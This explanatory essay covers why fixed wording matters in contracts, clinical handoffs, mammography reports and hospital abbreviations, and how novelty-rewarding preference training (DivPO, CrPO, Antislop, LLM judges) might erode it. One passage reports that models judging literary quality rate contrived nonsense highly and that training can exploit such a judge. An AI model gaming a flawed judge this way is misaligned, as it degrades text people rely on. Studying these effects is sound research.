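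The 286 participants were not lawyers. In the first experiment, about 200 people wrote laws against crimes such as burglary and drunk driving, as well as stories about those crimes. Some finished each text in one go, while others wrote a draft and then received further information to add, which imitates the way laws grow by amendment. Participants used more center-embedding in the laws than in the stories, and adding to a draft made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, about 80 people wrote laws and then explained them to an imaginary visitor from abroad. They used convoluted structures in the laws but largely dropped them in the explanations.

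This fits the magic spell idea well, because people who had never drafted a law still used legal-sounding language when writing one and dropped it when they only had to explain the rule. It doesn't rule out copying altogether, since amending one's own draft for a few minutes is a weak imitation of a law firm reusing a contract from 1985. Austin would have recognized the impulse to mark an utterance as one that does something. But a heading that reads "Offences" marks it just as clearly, without making readers hold half a sentence in memory.

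The lawyers' ratings of enforceability need more careful interpretation. They are opinions about short excerpts, and no judge ruled on any of the contracts. The researchers also took care to keep the meaning the same in both versions, which a hurried drafter or a language model may fail to do. And an average rating can't show that every word in a contract is replaceable. The experiments give good grounds for simplifying sentence structure and for doubting that rare words are needed merely because they are traditional, but they don't support replacing "vessel" with "boat".

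### Separating operative wording from habit

Suppose a mower dealer's lawyer drafts this disclaimer: "Seller hereby expressly disclaims any and all warranties of whatsoever kind or nature, including without limitation the implied warranty of merchantability." The dealer asks a language model for a friendlier version to print in bold capitals above the signature.

"We can't promise it's a great mower" is the friendliest answer, and a rater who didn't know the statute might well choose it. But it omits "merchantability" and doesn't clearly exclude any warranty. "We give no warranty of merchantability" keeps the required word but is still a poor rewrite, because it excludes only one warranty and the original excluded them all. "We give no warranties, including any warranty of merchantability" keeps both the word and the scope. It drops "hereby expressly", "any and all" and "of whatsoever kind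 or nature", which the dealer probably doesn't need. Whether to drop "without limitation" is less clear. Some lawyers would keep it to stop anyone arguing that the single example narrows the general exclusion, so a model that cut it should probably mention the cut.

In these cases, how old-fashioned a word sounds doesn't show whether it can be changed. "Hereby" and "merchantability" are both legal English, but only "merchantability" is in the statute. In the Australian vow, the couple can freely change "thee", the most ceremonious word, but they can't change the ordinary-sounding "everyone here" to "family and friends". The priest in Phoenix got a pronoun wrong. To find the operative wording, a drafter has to know who will judge the text, what that authority requires, and whether another clause depends on the same term. The rest is habit, which the user can keep or change, and some couples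 will want to keep "thee" because it is old.

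## Standard wording in medicine

Doctors and nurses often read a colleague's clinical notes in a hurry and treat the patient based on them. Clinicians therefore use standard language largely so that colleagues can find information quickly and notice when something is missing. If every note has a line for allergies, an empty line means that somebody forgot to ask, and the reader can then do so. When a free-form summary doesn't mention allergies, the reader can't tell whether the patient has none or the writer left them out.

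### Handing over a patient

When hospital doctors change shifts, the one leaving has to brief the one arriving on every patient. I-PASS is a widely used format for this handoff. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver, in which the arriving doctor repeats the main points back. An invented entry for a child with asthma might look like this:

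- Illness severity: stable.
- Patient summary: six-year-old with asthma, second day in hospital, improving, salbutamol every three hours.
- Action list: listen to his chest at 10 p.m.
- Contingency plan: if he needs salbutamol more often than every two hours, call intensive care.

A language model asked to make this read better might write: "This six-year-old is having a much better second day with his asthma and now needs salbutamol only every three hours. Please look in on him this evening, and escalate if he seems to be struggling." This version omits the time, the threshold and the team to call, though nothing in it is false. The night doctor must also read to the end to learn that this patient isn't the urgent one, whereas an I-PASS entry always begins with severity.

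*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known evidence for the format. The study followed residents (doctors in specialist training) in nine pediatric programs in the United States and Canada. At each site, the researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and counted again for six months at the same time of year. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable adverse events (harm resulting from an error) fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Non-preventable harm hardly changed, as one would expect if better handoffs were responsible. Handoffs took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

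When the researchers scored the written handoffs, they counted a to-do list as present if it contained tasks or a statement that there was nothing to do, but not if it was blank. A model trained to cut redundant text might well delete "nothing to do", and the next doctor would have to find out whether anyone had thought about what still needed doing.

The study had no control hospitals. The nurses who collected the data knew whether I-PASS was in use, although the doctors who classified the incidents did not. Handoffs improved at all nine sites, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one hospital, errors fell from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and without that hospital the overall drop would have been about 17%. Medication errors, the largest category, did not change significantly.

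The improvement also can't all be credited to the wording. Residents also had a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play and a computer module. Senior doctors watched them and gave feedback, and the hospitals ran a campaign with a logo and posters. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which parts of the program mattered most. After that much practice, residents might have improved with any sensible checklist.

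Later studies suggest that I-PASS improves handoffs, but its effect on patients is less clear. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, 70% of the staff who answered a survey thought communication and safety had improved. But rates of readmission, infection, blood clots and delirium did not differ significantly between roughly 1,000 patients before the change and 1,000 after it. Those outcomes depend on much besides handoffs, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, an audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, found improvement in every element of the handoff despite shortages and poor referral systems. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* describes the benefit for residents as clear, but leaves open how well the format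 lasts among experienced physicians.

Staff also tend to follow the format less closely over time. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this its most evident limitation, and cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. Software that keeps staff to the format seems to help, so a writing assistant that loosened the format would undermine the hospital's efforts to maintain it.

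### Breast imaging categories

Radiologists report mammograms in a vocabulary called BI-RADS, which the American College of Radiology (ACR) maintains. Each complete report ends with a category that tells the referring doctor how likely cancer is and what to do next. These are three of the categories in ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025):

| Category | Likelihood of cancer | Next step |
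|---|---|---|
| 2: Benign | essentially 0% | routine screening |
| 3: Probably benign | above 0%, up to 2% | another look, usually in six months |
| 4A: Low suspicion for malignancy | above 2%, up to 10% | tissue diagnosis, such as a biopsy |

"Probably benign" and "low suspicion for malignancy" mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English. A model that swapped one for the other for variety could send a woman for a needle biopsy she didn't need, or leave a lump with a 10% chance of being cancer without a biopsy for months.

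US regulators have allowed clinics a little freedom in wording. In guidance on an earlier version of the federal rules, Iowa's health department (Iowa HHS) told clinics to state the category as written but also listed approved equivalents. The Australian marriage vow likewise allows different wording with the same effect.

The vocabulary also changes. ACR (2025) lists the revisions in its latest manual, many of which deal with terms that people had mixed up. The manual replaces "lobular", which an older edition used to describe some masses, with "lobulated", so that nobody confuses the shape of a mass with lobular breast cancer. It drops "popcorn-like" as a description of certain calcium deposits, partly because radiologists are giving up comparisons with food. It also moves the comparison with earlier scans from fourth place in a mammogram report to second. ACR tells everyone when it changes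 a word, but a radiologist who privately switched from "lobulated" to "scalloped" would leave next year's radiologist wondering whether anything had changed.

### Abbreviations that hospitals ban

Some medical standards only forbid certain wording. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, traces its "Do Not Use" list of abbreviations to an alert it issued in 2001 (*Facts About the “Do Not Use” List/Prohibited Abbreviations*). Wolters Kluwer (2026), a medical publisher, still prints the list on a pocket card for clinicians.

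The *Official "Do Not Use" List* bans "U" for "unit" because readers can mistake it for a zero, so that "10U" of insulin is read as 100 units. It also bans "QD" (daily) and "QOD" (every other day) because readers mistake them for each other, which doubles or halves the dose. A model that wrote "daily" three times and then switched to "QD" to avoid repetition would replace a safe word with a banned abbreviation.

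Whether to write a trailing zero depends on the document. A prescription must use "1 mg" rather than "1.0 mg", because anyone who misses the decimal point will give ten times the intended dose. But according to Becker's ASC, a trade publication for surgery centers, the commission permits the zero where it shows how precise a value is, as in laboratory results. A potassium level of "4.0" has been measured to the nearest tenth, while "4" could stand for anything from about 3.5 to 4.5, so deleting the zero from a laboratory report would be a mistake.

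### What patients make of clinical language

Wording that helps a colleague can mislead the patient, who now often reads the same documents online. *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases* (Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 215 adults without medical training at the Minnesota State Fair. "Negative" is the usual example of a confusing medical word, but 96% knew that a negative cancer screening result was good news, perhaps because the pandemic had made negative tests familiar. A "negative" blood culture was harder to understand. When the result was described that way, 186 people understood it, compared with 208 when the wording was that the test showed no infection.

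Participants understood other phrases much less well. A third did not know that "your nodes are positive" meant that the cancer had spread. Only 41% took "neuro exam is grossly intact" as good news, and only 21% realized that "impressive" X-ray findings were generally bad. Only four people knew that an "occult infection" is a hidden one, and more than that thought it had something to do with a curse. Just 11% knew that "NPO" meant they should not eat or drink. When the wording was "nothing by mouth", 75% understood, so one patient in four might still eat before surgery. About two thirds of the participants had a university degree, so the general public would probably do no better.

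### Trials of plain-language rewriting

Researchers have asked language models to translate clinical documents for patients, and most trials find that readers understand more.

Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*, gave 48 people trained to play patients a German hospital discharge letter and GPT-4's version of it, in random order. For each of three letters, doctors had listed 24 safety points, such as changes in medication. Participants missed 34.8% of the points with the original letters and 24.3% with GPT-4's versions. But GPT-4's letters omitted five of the 72 points, and the researchers excluded those five from the comparison for both versions. If the five counted as missed, GPT-4's figure would rise to roughly 30%. About half the gain would then disappear, assuming that readers of the original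 letters would have missed those five as often as the rest.

*Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (Bert, Rosset and colleagues, 2026) compared an invented discharge letter with GPT-4's version of it. The Italian study recruited 341 adults online and assigned each to one version by whether their age was odd or even. The median score was 4 out of 5 with GPT-4's version and 2 with the original. The two versions scored almost the same on an Italian readability index, so the improvement must have come from something the index doesn't measure, perhaps the clearer organization and explanations. GPT-4's version did not help people find the date of the follow-up appointment.

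It did help readers with medical knowledge. In a second experiment, with 791 medical and nursing students, the median score rose from 3 to 4 out of 6. So some of the difficulty in discharge letters comes from bad writing. Similarly, lawyers remembered more of a contract when it was written without legalese. But the questions about the letters covered what a patient needs to know, and a doctor taking over the patient's care would need other details too.

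*A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification of Oncologic CT* (2025) compared standard scan reports with versions simplified by the model Llama 3.3 and reviewed by a radiologist. Of the 200 patients with cancer, half received their standard report and half the simplified version. Median reading time was seven minutes for the standard reports and two for the simplified ones, and patients given the simplified version reported understanding far more. Radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the simplified reports, omissions in 7% and inappropriate additions in 3%. They rated 4% of the simplified reports as having severe factual errors and 4% as having severe omissions.

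Those figures are worse than the average in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies. Lay readers rated their understanding at 2.16 out of 5 for the original reports and 4.04 for the simplified versions. About 7.2% of the simplified reports contained some error and 0.9% contained a clinically significant one, though the second figure comes from only two studies. Most of the studies used models that developers have since replaced with much stronger ones, so error rates today are probably lower.

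Consent forms are a harder case, because patients use them to decide whether to accept a risk. *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which ChatGPT-4o rewrote liver surgery forms from seven Korean hospitals for a twelve-year-old's reading level, with instructions to keep all essential information. The average sentence shrank from 15 words to 9. Liver surgeons, without knowing which version they were reading, rated the simplified risk descriptions lower, at 1.92 against 2.29. The difference fell just short of statistical significance in a simple comparison, but was significant in a model that allowed for differences between hospitals and raters. The simplified forms generally still listed all the complications, but often lost detail about how severe they could be and how doctors would manage them. Patients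 may not notice that this detail is missing, but a list that gives liver failure no more space than a sore throat does little to help them decide about an operation.

*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a 2026 review, concludes that readability alone can't show that a text has kept its meaning. The studies it covers in plastic, oral and general surgery produced shorter or more readable documents, but none showed that patients understood more or made better decisions.

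Even a plain-language medical text needs consistent terms, as a contract does. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite five medical documents with a setting that makes the model less likely to repeat words it has already used. A patient whose letter says "blood thinner" in one paragraph and "anticoagulant" in the next may think she has two drugs to take.

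### One mammogram, two documents

American mammography clinics write the same result twice. The referring doctor gets the report with its BI-RADS category, and federal law entitles the patient to a summary "in terms easily understood by a lay person", according to ACR's *Mammography Sample Lay Report Letters*. The *Sample Lay Letter for Negative or Benign Finding(s)* uses one phrase, "no sign of breast cancer", for both categories. The news is equally good for the patient either way, but a radiologist wants to know which category it was because a harmless lump already on record will not cause alarm next year.

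The same principle applies to omissions. In *Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline for simplification*, a tool that simplified 100 bowel cancer scan reports left out minor findings, such as kidney cysts, in 39% of them, but omitted nothing that required action. Many patients would be glad not to read about the cysts, but the omission would be a fault in a report for the next radiologist, who may need to know whether a cyst is new.

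Some wording is fixed even in letters written for patients, however. A US Food and Drug Administration rule (FDA, 2023) requires the patient's mammogram summary to state whether she has dense breast tissue, which makes cancer harder to see. According to ACR's *FDA Responses to Questions*, clinics must include the official density statements verbatim in both the doctor's report and the patient's letter. A model may therefore rewrite most of the letter but must keep the density statement unchanged.

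So the right form depends mainly on who will read it, and a request to "make this report clearer" could come from a patient or from the radiologist who wrote it. When it's unclear who is asking, the model can leave the report unchanged and put a plain explanation beside it. Alabed and colleagues found that patients want both versions anyway, so they can check one against the other.

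## How training comes to reward novelty

Preference training ordinarily makes a model more conventional. People who compare responses tend to choose familiar text, and the model learns to write it. This may suit warranty disclaimers and discharge letters, but it also means that thousands of users who ask for a story get much the same one. Developers began to reward novelty to correct this.

### Raters prefer familiar text

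Psychologists have found that people like things better when they have met them before, and that text which is easy to take in also seems truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed that the same tendency affects the judgements behind preference training. They call it typicality bias, and they write the reward that raters' choices imply as:

$$R = U + \alpha \log p_0(y \mid x) + \text{noise}$$

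Here $R$ is the reward, and $U$ is how well response $y$ really serves prompt $x$. The middle term measures typicality. In it, $p_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the response under a base model, a language model with no preference training, which therefore gives ordinary responses a high probability. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much typicality counts, and would be zero if raters cared only about quality.

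To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for how correct and how helpful each response is. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. When two responses differ in typicality by one standard deviation, the more typical one is rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

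That preference is mild, and some of it may be good judgement, since the more typical of two equally correct answers may well be easier to follow. Zhang and colleagues also checked four other datasets, in which the preferred response was the more probable one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. Most of those datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so typical responses may sometimes have been preferred because they were correct.

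### How a mild preference narrows a model's range

In the standard form of preference training, developers maximize the reward minus a penalty for straying from the original model. The size of the penalty is $\beta$. Zhang and colleagues show that, if raters have typicality bias, the best model by this standard is:

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto e^{U/\beta} \cdot p_0(y \mid x)^{\gamma}$$

The power $\gamma$ equals $1 + \alpha/\beta$, so it is above 1 whenever raters have the bias. When several responses are equally good, the factor $e^{U/\beta}$ is the same for all of them, and only their typicality makes a difference. Suppose a base model opens a wedding poem with roses 50% of the time, with the sea 30% of the time and with a kitchen table 20% of the time, and that the three openings are equally good. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, $\gamma$ is 2, and the share of roses rises to 66%. If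 $\beta$ is only 0.1, $\gamma$ is 6. Roses then open 95% of the poems and the kitchen table about one in 250, although no rater had anything against kitchen tables. (The estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 don't fit straight into this formula, because they come from the average probability per word or piece of a word, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response.)

Real models can be about this repetitive. When Lanchantin and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 10,000 random people, it used about 255 first names, 74 cities of birth and 38 occupations. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models told to choose among options with equal probability chose the same option in more than 94% of calls.

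Typicality bias is only one cause of repetitive output. Lanchantin and colleagues note that a model trained purely to maximize reward can put all its probability on one of several equally rewarded responses without lowering its reward. Some repeated details come from particular training examples. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and the name Elias to 3,053 stories that its developers had used after the first stage of training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are instead more varied than the text they are supposed to match, and that model families differ in the training stage at which they lose most of their variety.

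A typical response also does not always take the form the user expects. Typicality bias helps preserve the statutory question when a user asks for Article 1:67 of the Dutch Civil Code, but it probably favours stock romantic language over the legal declaration when the user asks for a light-hearted wedding ceremony.

### Why developers want more variety

Variety in a model's output helps users who want stories or slogans, but developers have their own reasons to train for it. They often train new models on text that older models wrote, and repetitive text makes poor training material. They also train models by letting them attempt a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. *PRISM* (2026) explains that this kind of learning stalls when all the attempts are variants of one solution. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) makes the same point about mathematical proofs, where repeated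 attempts help only if they follow different lines of reasoning. A developer might therefore train for variety to improve a model's mathematics, without intending any effect on how it words a will.

One remedy needs no training. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five responses and the probability of each. They reason that the most typical reply to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is the stock coffee joke, while the most typical reply to a request for five jokes with probabilities is a spread of jokes. In creative writing, this raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. It is also safe for conventional documents, since someone who wants a standard lease can ask for just one. But few users would think to ask for five responses with probabilities, and writing five takes more computing than writing one. Most of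 the other remedies change the model itself.

### Making rare responses the preferred ones

Many of these methods modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model straight from pairs of responses. For each pair, training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^w \mid x)}{p_{\text{SFT}}(y^w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^l \mid x)}{p_{\text{SFT}}(y^l \mid x)}\right)$$

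The preferred response is $y^w$ and the rejected one is $y^l$. The model in training is $p_\theta$, and $p_{\text{SFT}}$ is the same model before this stage. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, the expression in brackets is 0, and $\sigma$ gives 0.5. If the model then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta$ at 0.1, $\sigma$ rises only to about 0.53, so training can still raise it a lot by moving the probabilities further in the same direction.

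Nothing in the formula records why a response was preferred. A rater might have chosen it because it was accurate, polite or merely unusual, and DPO treats all three cases alike. The choice of pairs therefore matters a great deal, and Lanchantin and colleagues change exactly that. Their method, Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), works as follows:

1. The model writes many responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
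2. Responses near the top score form one group, and responses near the bottom score form another.
3. The most unusual response in the top group becomes the preferred one.
4. The most commonplace response in the bottom group becomes the rejected one.

Ordinary DPO pairs the best response with the worst. To decide which response is unusual, the researchers tried using the model's own probabilities, word frequency, and another language model's assessment.

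In one test, each model listed five words for a story called "The Eyes of the World", repeating the task 16 times. The model trained with ordinary DPO used 31 different words and wrote "witness" 11 times. The DivPO model used 58 different words, with the same average reward. Across the whole story test, one DivPO setting increased diversity by 74.6% and lowered quality by 6.4% compared with DPO.

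The task of inventing random people shows more clearly how the method can work against a common answer. An automatic check gave a score of 1 to any answer in the right format, so all valid answers tied. Lanchantin and colleagues put every valid answer into both groups, so a rare valid answer became the preferred one and a common valid answer became the rejected one. When the models trained on fresh responses generated during training, the average share of distinct names, cities and occupations was 8.5% with DPO and 54.1% with DivPO.

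This is a sensible way to get more names. Suppose somebody used the same recipe for baptisms, with a check only for the names of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. "I baptize you" and "We baptize you" would both score 1. A model that had learned from ordinary liturgies would write "I" far more often, so the recipe would mark "I" as rejected and "we" as preferred, and train the model to make the same mistake as the priest in Phoenix.

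*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) changes only how much each pair counts. Its method, Diversified DPO, multiplies $\ell_{\text{DPO}}$ by the preferred response's distance from the other responses to the same prompt, so the model learns most from good responses that are unlike the rest. The best model trained this way, with 8 billion parameters, produced writing as diverse as a human-written dataset and similar in quality to that of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the best models in the comparison. In an example reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, the prompt was "Why are you shaking, my love? You're king now." GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers, while the retrained model's stories included one about bear princes and another set underwater.

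Such results may overstate how different the stories are. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that emotional arcs and types of opening still converged in models trained to preserve diversity. If the training varies the words more than the story, it does the opposite of what a contract needs, since the parties usually want their own terms in familiar language. Newer methods aim to vary more than vocabulary. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) train for quality and for variety of meaning across a group of responses.

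### Creative Preference Optimization

Ismayilzada and colleagues extend the weighting idea from diversity to all four of their measures. Their method, Creative Preference Optimization (CrPO), multiplies each pair's $\ell_{\text{DPO}}$ by a weight that depends on the preferred response:

$$w = \lambda_d D + \lambda_n N + \lambda_s S + \lambda_q Q$$

$D$, $N$, $S$ and $Q$ are the response's scores for diversity, novelty, surprise and quality, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. The developer chooses the four $\lambda$ values. The method is the same as Diversified DPO when $\lambda_d$ is 1 and the others are 0.

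The training data came from psychologists' creativity tests. The full collection has more than 200,000 human responses to tasks such as thinking of new uses for an object, inventing metaphors and solving everyday problems. At least two people rated each response for creativity. For training, Ismayilzada and colleagues used only English responses whose raters all agreed. They paired responses to the same prompt if their ratings differed enough, and labelled the higher-rated response as preferred. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on the resulting 42,058 pairs.

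The retrained models scored well above GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for novelty, diversity and surprise, and their quality scores remained high. Each weight mainly improved its intended measure. Adding the quality weight raised quality but reduced originality somewhat. A $\lambda$ of 0.5 produced most of the gain, and larger values usually added little or made results slightly worse. On NoveltyBench, a separate test of how varied a model's answers are, the CrPO models set a new record for novelty.

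People agreed with the automatic scores, at least on one task. In 320 blind comparisons of sentence completions, the model with the diversity, novelty and surprise weights beat all four comparison models. The version that also had the quality weight did slightly worse. But the instructions asked people to choose the more creative response, so the result doesn't show which response they would rather have received. The researchers had also used the automatic scores to pick each model's best responses beforehand. They advise against using the models where safety is critical, partly because they noticed side effects outside the creative tasks.

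One comparison model was trained with plain DPO on the same pairs, without any of the four weights, and it still outperformed the commercial models. Much of the push towards originality therefore seems to come from the labels, and the weights strengthen it.

### What the weights do to a set formula

The equations allow a prediction about how CrPO would affect fixed wording, but no experiment in the CrPO paper tests it.

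If the preferred response to the prompt asking for the registrar's question at a Dutch wedding is always the statutory version, word for word, then the distance between preferred responses is 0, and so is $D$. The novelty score measures how far apart in meaning the words within a response are and compares this with the same figure for the reference set. That set contains only copies of the response, so $N$ is also 0. A formula that the reference language model can predict almost perfectly has the lowest possible surprise, so $S$ is at or near 0 after rescaling.

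The table compares this pair with one from a creative task. The scores are invented, and every $\lambda$ in use is 1.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | $D$ | $N$ | $S$ | $Q$ | Weight without quality | Weight with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory question | Romantic question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Fresh metaphor | Stale metaphor | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

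Without the quality weight, the model learns nothing from the registrar's pair. It doesn't learn to avoid the statutory question either, because the weights can't be negative and so can't turn a preferred response into a rejected one. With the quality weight, the pair counts, but only a third as much as the metaphor. Even that assumes the reward model scores a correct legal formula as good writing.

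This is an extreme case. Ismayilzada and colleagues removed duplicate responses from their data, so no prompt had preferred responses that were all identical. But near-identical responses would also get very low weights, and many conventional documents would be nearly identical to one another.

An ignored pair may still matter, because developers include such pairs to keep a model's existing behaviour from changing as it trains on other examples, and a pair with no weight can't do that. A developer who mixed a few thousand correct legal forms into creative training data, to preserve the model's ability to write them, might find that the weighting had removed most of that protection.

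Labels can do more direct damage when raters are asked which text is more creative but the user needs the one that works. If raters judged the three wedding questions for creativity, they would probably put the romantic version first and the statutory version last. With the romantic version as the preferred response and the statutory version as the rejected one, DPO would lower the statutory version's probability relative to the romantic one. The weights would add to this effect if the romantic version differed from the other preferred responses.

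### Penalties for overused phrases

Some developers target particular phrases. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove the stock expressions that make fiction by language models easy to recognize. They had each model they studied write 2,000 pieces from creative writing prompts on Reddit, then divided the frequency of each word or phrase by its frequency in human writing. In the output of Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common as in human text, and phrases about hearts hammering against ribs were about 1,200 times as common.

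Their Antislop Sampler checks the text as the model writes it. When a banned phrase appears, the sampler goes back to where the phrase began, lowers the probability of its first piece, and lets the model choose again. The new probability is

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

where $s$ is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. Below full strength, a phrase can survive if the context makes it likely enough. A model that avoids "tapestry" in most stories can still use it in an essay about tapestries.

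The same feature gives fixed wording some protection. Suppose "solemnly" is on the list because a model overuses it in fantasy novels, and a user asks for the US president's oath of office. After "I do", the model gives "solemnly" a probability of 99%. A ban of strength 0.1 divides that by 10, but once the probabilities are rescaled to total 100%, "solemnly" still has a chance of about 91%. At strength 0.2 the chance is about 50%, and at 0.3 it is 9%. (These figures ignore a filter that the sampler uses to remove implausible words.) The oath would therefore usually stay intact under a light ban but not under a moderately strong one.

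Going back and choosing again reduced the speed of writing by 69% to 96%, so Paech and colleagues also devised a way to train the ban into the model. They stop a text just before a banned phrase and train the model to prefer several alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, the model is trained to prefer names such as Nadia or Freya over Elara. The adjustment stops once the alternatives score higher than the banned choice by a set margin, and a penalty keeps the scores of all other words close to where they were.

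This training removed between 83% and 92% of the banned phrases and kept writing quality within 1% of the original. Ordinary DPO on the same examples removed 80% to 82% and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points out of 100. This training also kept the models' scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge within 1% to 3% of the originals. None of these tests measures whether the model can still reproduce a formula word for word.

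Legal and medical terms are unlikely to get onto the list, since it comes from stories. If a developer built the list from a model's whole output but still compared it with novels and Reddit fiction, the list would include such terms. "Merchantability" is rare in novels, so a model that drafts a normal number of disclaimers would seem to overuse it badly.

### Judges that like ornate prose

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model judge the responses instead. Training then rewards whatever that model rates highly, which can include strange writing. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published in The Star, describes experiments by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Munich's Ludwig Maximilian University. He began with a few plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a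 surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions with references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models to rate their literary quality out of 10.

The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on. One highly rated passage included the words "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Adding nonsense to an argument could also change how the models rated it, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

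Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5. He later noticed that GPT described some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment", and suspected that OpenAI had trained it to recognize them. If so, the fix was narrow, because his follow-up found the same preference in models up to GPT-5.4. He warns that this preference can pass from one generation of models to the next when models evaluate each other's output during development.

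This looks like the reverse of typicality bias, since Heilig's nonsense is extremely atypical text, but a model judge can show both preferences. Zhang and colleagues found that preferred responses tended to be more typical, including in a dataset of judgements made by GPT-4 instead of people. Perhaps a model favours conventional answers to everyday questions but strange text when asked to judge literary quality. If so, the wording of the judge's instructions could determine whether training rewards conventional or strange writing.

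Henry Shevlin, of the University of Cambridge, told AFP it wasn't clear to him that people are so very different. Model judges can also be much better than people. In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grzes and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3 Opus rank 90 poems in small batches and compared its rankings with a standard based on where the poems had appeared. The correlation with that standard was 0.87, compared with 0.38 for the best result from non-expert human judges.

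These findings are compatible. Sawicki and colleagues used poems that people had written, while Heilig searched for text that would fool the judge. Training is more like Heilig's search, because it keeps moving the model towards whatever scores highest. A judge that does well on real poems may do badly once thousands of attempts during training have exposed its weaknesses.

A judge with good literary taste may still be the wrong judge for a notice or a form. Moëll had a DeepSeek model sort 30 texts, from classics to anonymous forum posts, into six levels of quality, and it placed 79.3% of them correctly. Its reasoning gave intention more weight than correctness and favored craft, depth and a distinctive voice. Those standards are reasonable for a novel, but they would give a hospital's "nothing by mouth" sign a low score, and training on such scores would reward a model for making the sign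 more distinctive.

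## Evidence that the pull towards novelty reaches conventional writing

Rewarding a model for unusual stories may also change how it writes wills, even if the developer never considered them. This is spillover, in which training on one kind of task changes what the model does on another. Some spillover is likely because the same weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) produce both kinds of text.

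To measure directly whether the pull towards novelty reaches conventional writing, researchers could train one copy of a model with a reward for novelty and another without, then ask both for warranty disclaimers, discharge letters and marriage declarations. Ismayilzada and colleagues have suitable models but tested them on creative tasks. Other researchers have measured how creativity affects answers to trivia, exam questions and puzzles, or have compared models' style with people's. These results are indirect evidence, and some are much more relevant than others.

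### Steering a model towards creativity

A trivia question, like a request for the registrar's question at a Dutch wedding, has one right answer that the model must reproduce. Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, tested whether making a model more creative makes it worse at trivia. They used two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

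They first had each model write pairs of very short stories from 50 sets of three words, such as "petrol, diesel, pump". For each pair, one prompt ruled out the obvious plot and the other asked for a straightforward story. They used the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of story as a "creativity direction", a long list of numbers. Adding it to the model's activity at every step of writing pushes the model towards creativity, and subtracting it pushes the model away. This technique, called steering, doesn't change the model's weights.

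The table gives accuracy on 2,000 trivia questions and a creativity score, which measures how far a story's meaning jumps from one sentence to the next.

| Steering strength | Trivia accuracy, one model | Story score | Trivia accuracy, other model | Story score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (away from creativity) | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
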